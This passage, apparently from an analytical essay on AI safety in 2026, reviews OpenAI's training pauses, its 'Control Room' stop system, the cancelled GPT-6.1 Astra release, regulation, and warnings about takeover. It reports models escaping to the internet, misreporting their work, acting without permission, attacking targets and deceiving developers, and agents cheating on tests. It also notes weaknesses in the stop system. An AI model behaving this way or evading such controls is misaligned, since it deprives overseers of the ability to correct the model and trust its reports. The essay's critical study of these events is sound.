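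OpenAI had written a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough) for this training. According to the company's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was right. Dickson had warned that mathematical proofs of safety have the same weakness.

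OpenAI stopped the run that day and soon extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. By 24 October, the most advanced training was running again, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Instead of resuming training of the model that had got online, the company planned a new run with better alignment.

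This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to need more. OpenAI could pause because the model was still on computers it owned, which would no longer be true after a successful escape.

### Stopping unless told to continue

In November OpenAI described a new system for stopping models on its research computers. Whenever a job requests more output from a model, software checks whether the job still has permission to run. If a monitor or a person has marked the job for stopping, the software blocks the request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that a job can still continue for up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

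The system also stops all model output if the system itself fails, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted their chips to have the same property. In September, a shutdown mechanism failed and the model kept running. Under the new arrangement, the model should stop if the central system fails.

Control Room would have reduced the two and a half hours in September to 35 seconds, but it wouldn't have made the first alert arrive any sooner, so detection is now the slower part. If a machine worked fifty times as fast as people, like the company in Aguirre's story of the slow chief executive, it could do about half an hour of human work in 35 seconds and more than twelve hours of it in 15 minutes. The switch also works only on computers that ask for permission, so it can't stop a copy of a model on a stranger's computer.

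The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Vinge's argument that competition would defeat safety rules depends on how large this extra demand is. At the DeepMind researchers' rate of growth, tenfold a year, a company that needed 20% more computing power for all its work would fall only about a month behind an otherwise equal rival. That delay seems tolerable, although a month matters to companies that are racing.

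In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, during the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision Russell later welcomed. The company had built the model to handle harder tasks with less human help. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, describes it as more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. The new model sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

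OpenAI's own testers found these faults before any customer had the model, and no harm resulted. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved by becoming less lazy. She described a trade-off between a model that stays within its task and one that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle. The robot in the off-switch game faced a similar choice between asking and acting. Customers want an agent that finishes the job, but a developer who trains for persistence has to be careful not to train out the habit of asking.

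Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, thinks the model was a faulty product, not a super-hacker or a self-aware machine, and that OpenAI deserves credit for not releasing it. Pearl thinks people shouldn't read much more into the case than that.

Jackson agrees that the decision looks right but thinks a private company shouldn't have been the one to make it. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a less patient competitor could have profited. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, so outsiders had to trust the company to correct the faults.

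The tests hadn't kept every worrying model off the market, either. On the day the news broke, Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did, sometimes inventing identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the result concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

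### Did control work?

There is a reasonable case that control worked. People stopped the systems in all these incidents, and testers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. Companies also learned from their mistakes. OpenAI's switch failed in September, and by November the company had a better one. This is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to deal with a normal technology.

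TechRadar objects to calling the agents "rogue". On this view, they did what they had been trained to do. OpenAI had pushed them to solve a test, and cheating was a way to solve it. That helps explain the attack on Hugging Face, but it isn't very reassuring. Russell had used the story of King Midas to warn about such machines, which do what their training rewards instead of what their developers want.

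The favourable record also leaves out any incident that nobody noticed or reported. If overseers caught nine in ten escapes, a list of 18 caught escapes would mean that about two others had gone unnoticed. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish. TechRadar reported that OpenAI took weeks to disclose that an agent had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such incidents.

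Surviving these accidents also doesn't show that people would survive the next ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2026 agents that people stopped had limited goals, usually getting an answer or a high score. A similar failure could be much harder to reverse if the system had a reason to stay out of reach.

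After the September incident, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a goal for the future, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers can't foresee. The same difficulty weakens Russell's comparison with aircraft certificates, because aircraft engineers can usually predict how a slightly larger wing will behave.

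### What governments could do

In June 2026 an American executive order set out a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly avoided creating a licensing requirement, and by itself it gave officials no power to stop a release.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes one analyst's view that the voluntary order and the government's other actions together amount to a licensing system in practice.

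Chesterman worried that legal tools assume a state can enforce its orders. The state could enforce its order against Anthropic because the company had offices, bank accounts and employees, and controlled the computers on which its models ran. The same order would have achieved much less against a model that anyone could already download.

Officials who can withdraw a model still need to know which models to withdraw. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing arrangement, so outsiders couldn't judge how good the tests were. Officials may also not want to use their power to withdraw models. In September President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Condon reports that Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead.

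The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month, would go much further. It would enact a prohibition like the one the Statement on Superintelligence called for in 2025. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a new government department. Congress hasn't passed it yet.

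Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban defines superintelligence too broadly. Chesterman had expected trouble with definitions, since a narrow one might miss a dangerous machine and a broad one might cover a useful product. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This ban would target the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion, but inspectors would still have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from programmers' ordinary use of AI.

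### How much time a delay buys

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments involved because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. According to TechSpot, Altman's support helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Antitrust laws exist to keep companies competing, but Vinge, Dung and Aguirre all expected competition to wear down safety.

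On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and powers to pace the most advanced AI. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice with fixed odds. This is a fair reason not to treat the Compton constant as fixed, but it is still necessary to estimate the risk for the choices companies are actually making.

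Amodei opposes a general pause. He thinks that it would be infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the benefits are too great to give up. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei's whole plan depends on the belief that AI can be built safely, because if nobody could control a superintelligence, building one more slowly would only postpone the loss of control.

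Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

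The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to research more capable ones. Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

A compulsory wait would guarantee the minimum generation time that rules out a singularity in Ord's analysis. The length of the wait also makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation doubles AI's capability and takes no time apart from the wait.

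| Compulsory wait | Generations in a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

Training also takes time, so real growth would be slower in every row. As long as training takes months, a 14-day wait changes little. The wait would matter more if AI made the rest of the work much faster, but 14 days would then be too short to restrain growth much.

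In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. Anthropic's smaller research continues in the meantime, and its rivals don't have to wait. Amodei could still be right that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice, because a delay can hurt one company a good deal and still give the world very little time. That is a good reason to want the same rule for everyone.

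David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a company of Anthropic's size can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the plan to hurt the company. But a rule that benefits a large company may also make people safer, and Sacks's charge doesn't address whether this one would. Legislators could reduce the advantage by applying the costly requirements only to the most capable models.

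*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a different kind of limit. Altman and his colleagues want companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and to raise that limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The first check would be whether people can still monitor a model. Setting the limit relative to human abilities fits the experiments on oversight, in which the risk depended on the gap between overseer and machine. But the proposal doesn't yet define the first limit or how a company would pass the check.

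### Whether to hand over decisions

People can also give up control deliberately. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited Amodei's earlier remarks about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly defended keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

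Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

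Amodei's distinction is clear for a car and a parliament but less clear for cases in between. An AI that recommends how a hospital should divide its budget is completing a task. If the managers always accept the recommendation and no longer know how to make their own, it is also governing the hospital. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose power through many small, sensible transfers like this one.

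People can hand over a decision and still keep control, as long as they can take the decision back. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate still gets the outcome they chose, and can find another surgeon. Taking a decision back from a machine becomes harder once people have lost the skill to make it themselves or their institution depends on the machine. None of the public statements in November included a test for whether people could still take a decision back.

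### Three warnings

That month Paul Christiano, who helped to develop both training on human feedback and Debate, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (2026) reported his reasons. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he fears they are learning to manipulate the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face shows a crude version of this manipulation. It doesn't show that such manipulation leads to a takeover, which would also require models to pursue power across many tasks and overcome people trying to stop them.

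Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. The claim about control is easier to support, since the companies admit in their own safety documents how much they don't know. The claim about timing is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute whether even very capable models will change the world that quickly.

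Tegmark objected to the conduct of one company, Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement he had signed. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. Amodei answers that a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better practice. He says that when new employees tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, the rivals become more interested in that practice. That may well be true of practices that are easy to copy, but being at the front also speeds up the race, as Amodei concedes.

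Some of the people who check Anthropic's models share part of the concern. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress tests, wrote in September that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and that his field would need new techniques to keep up.
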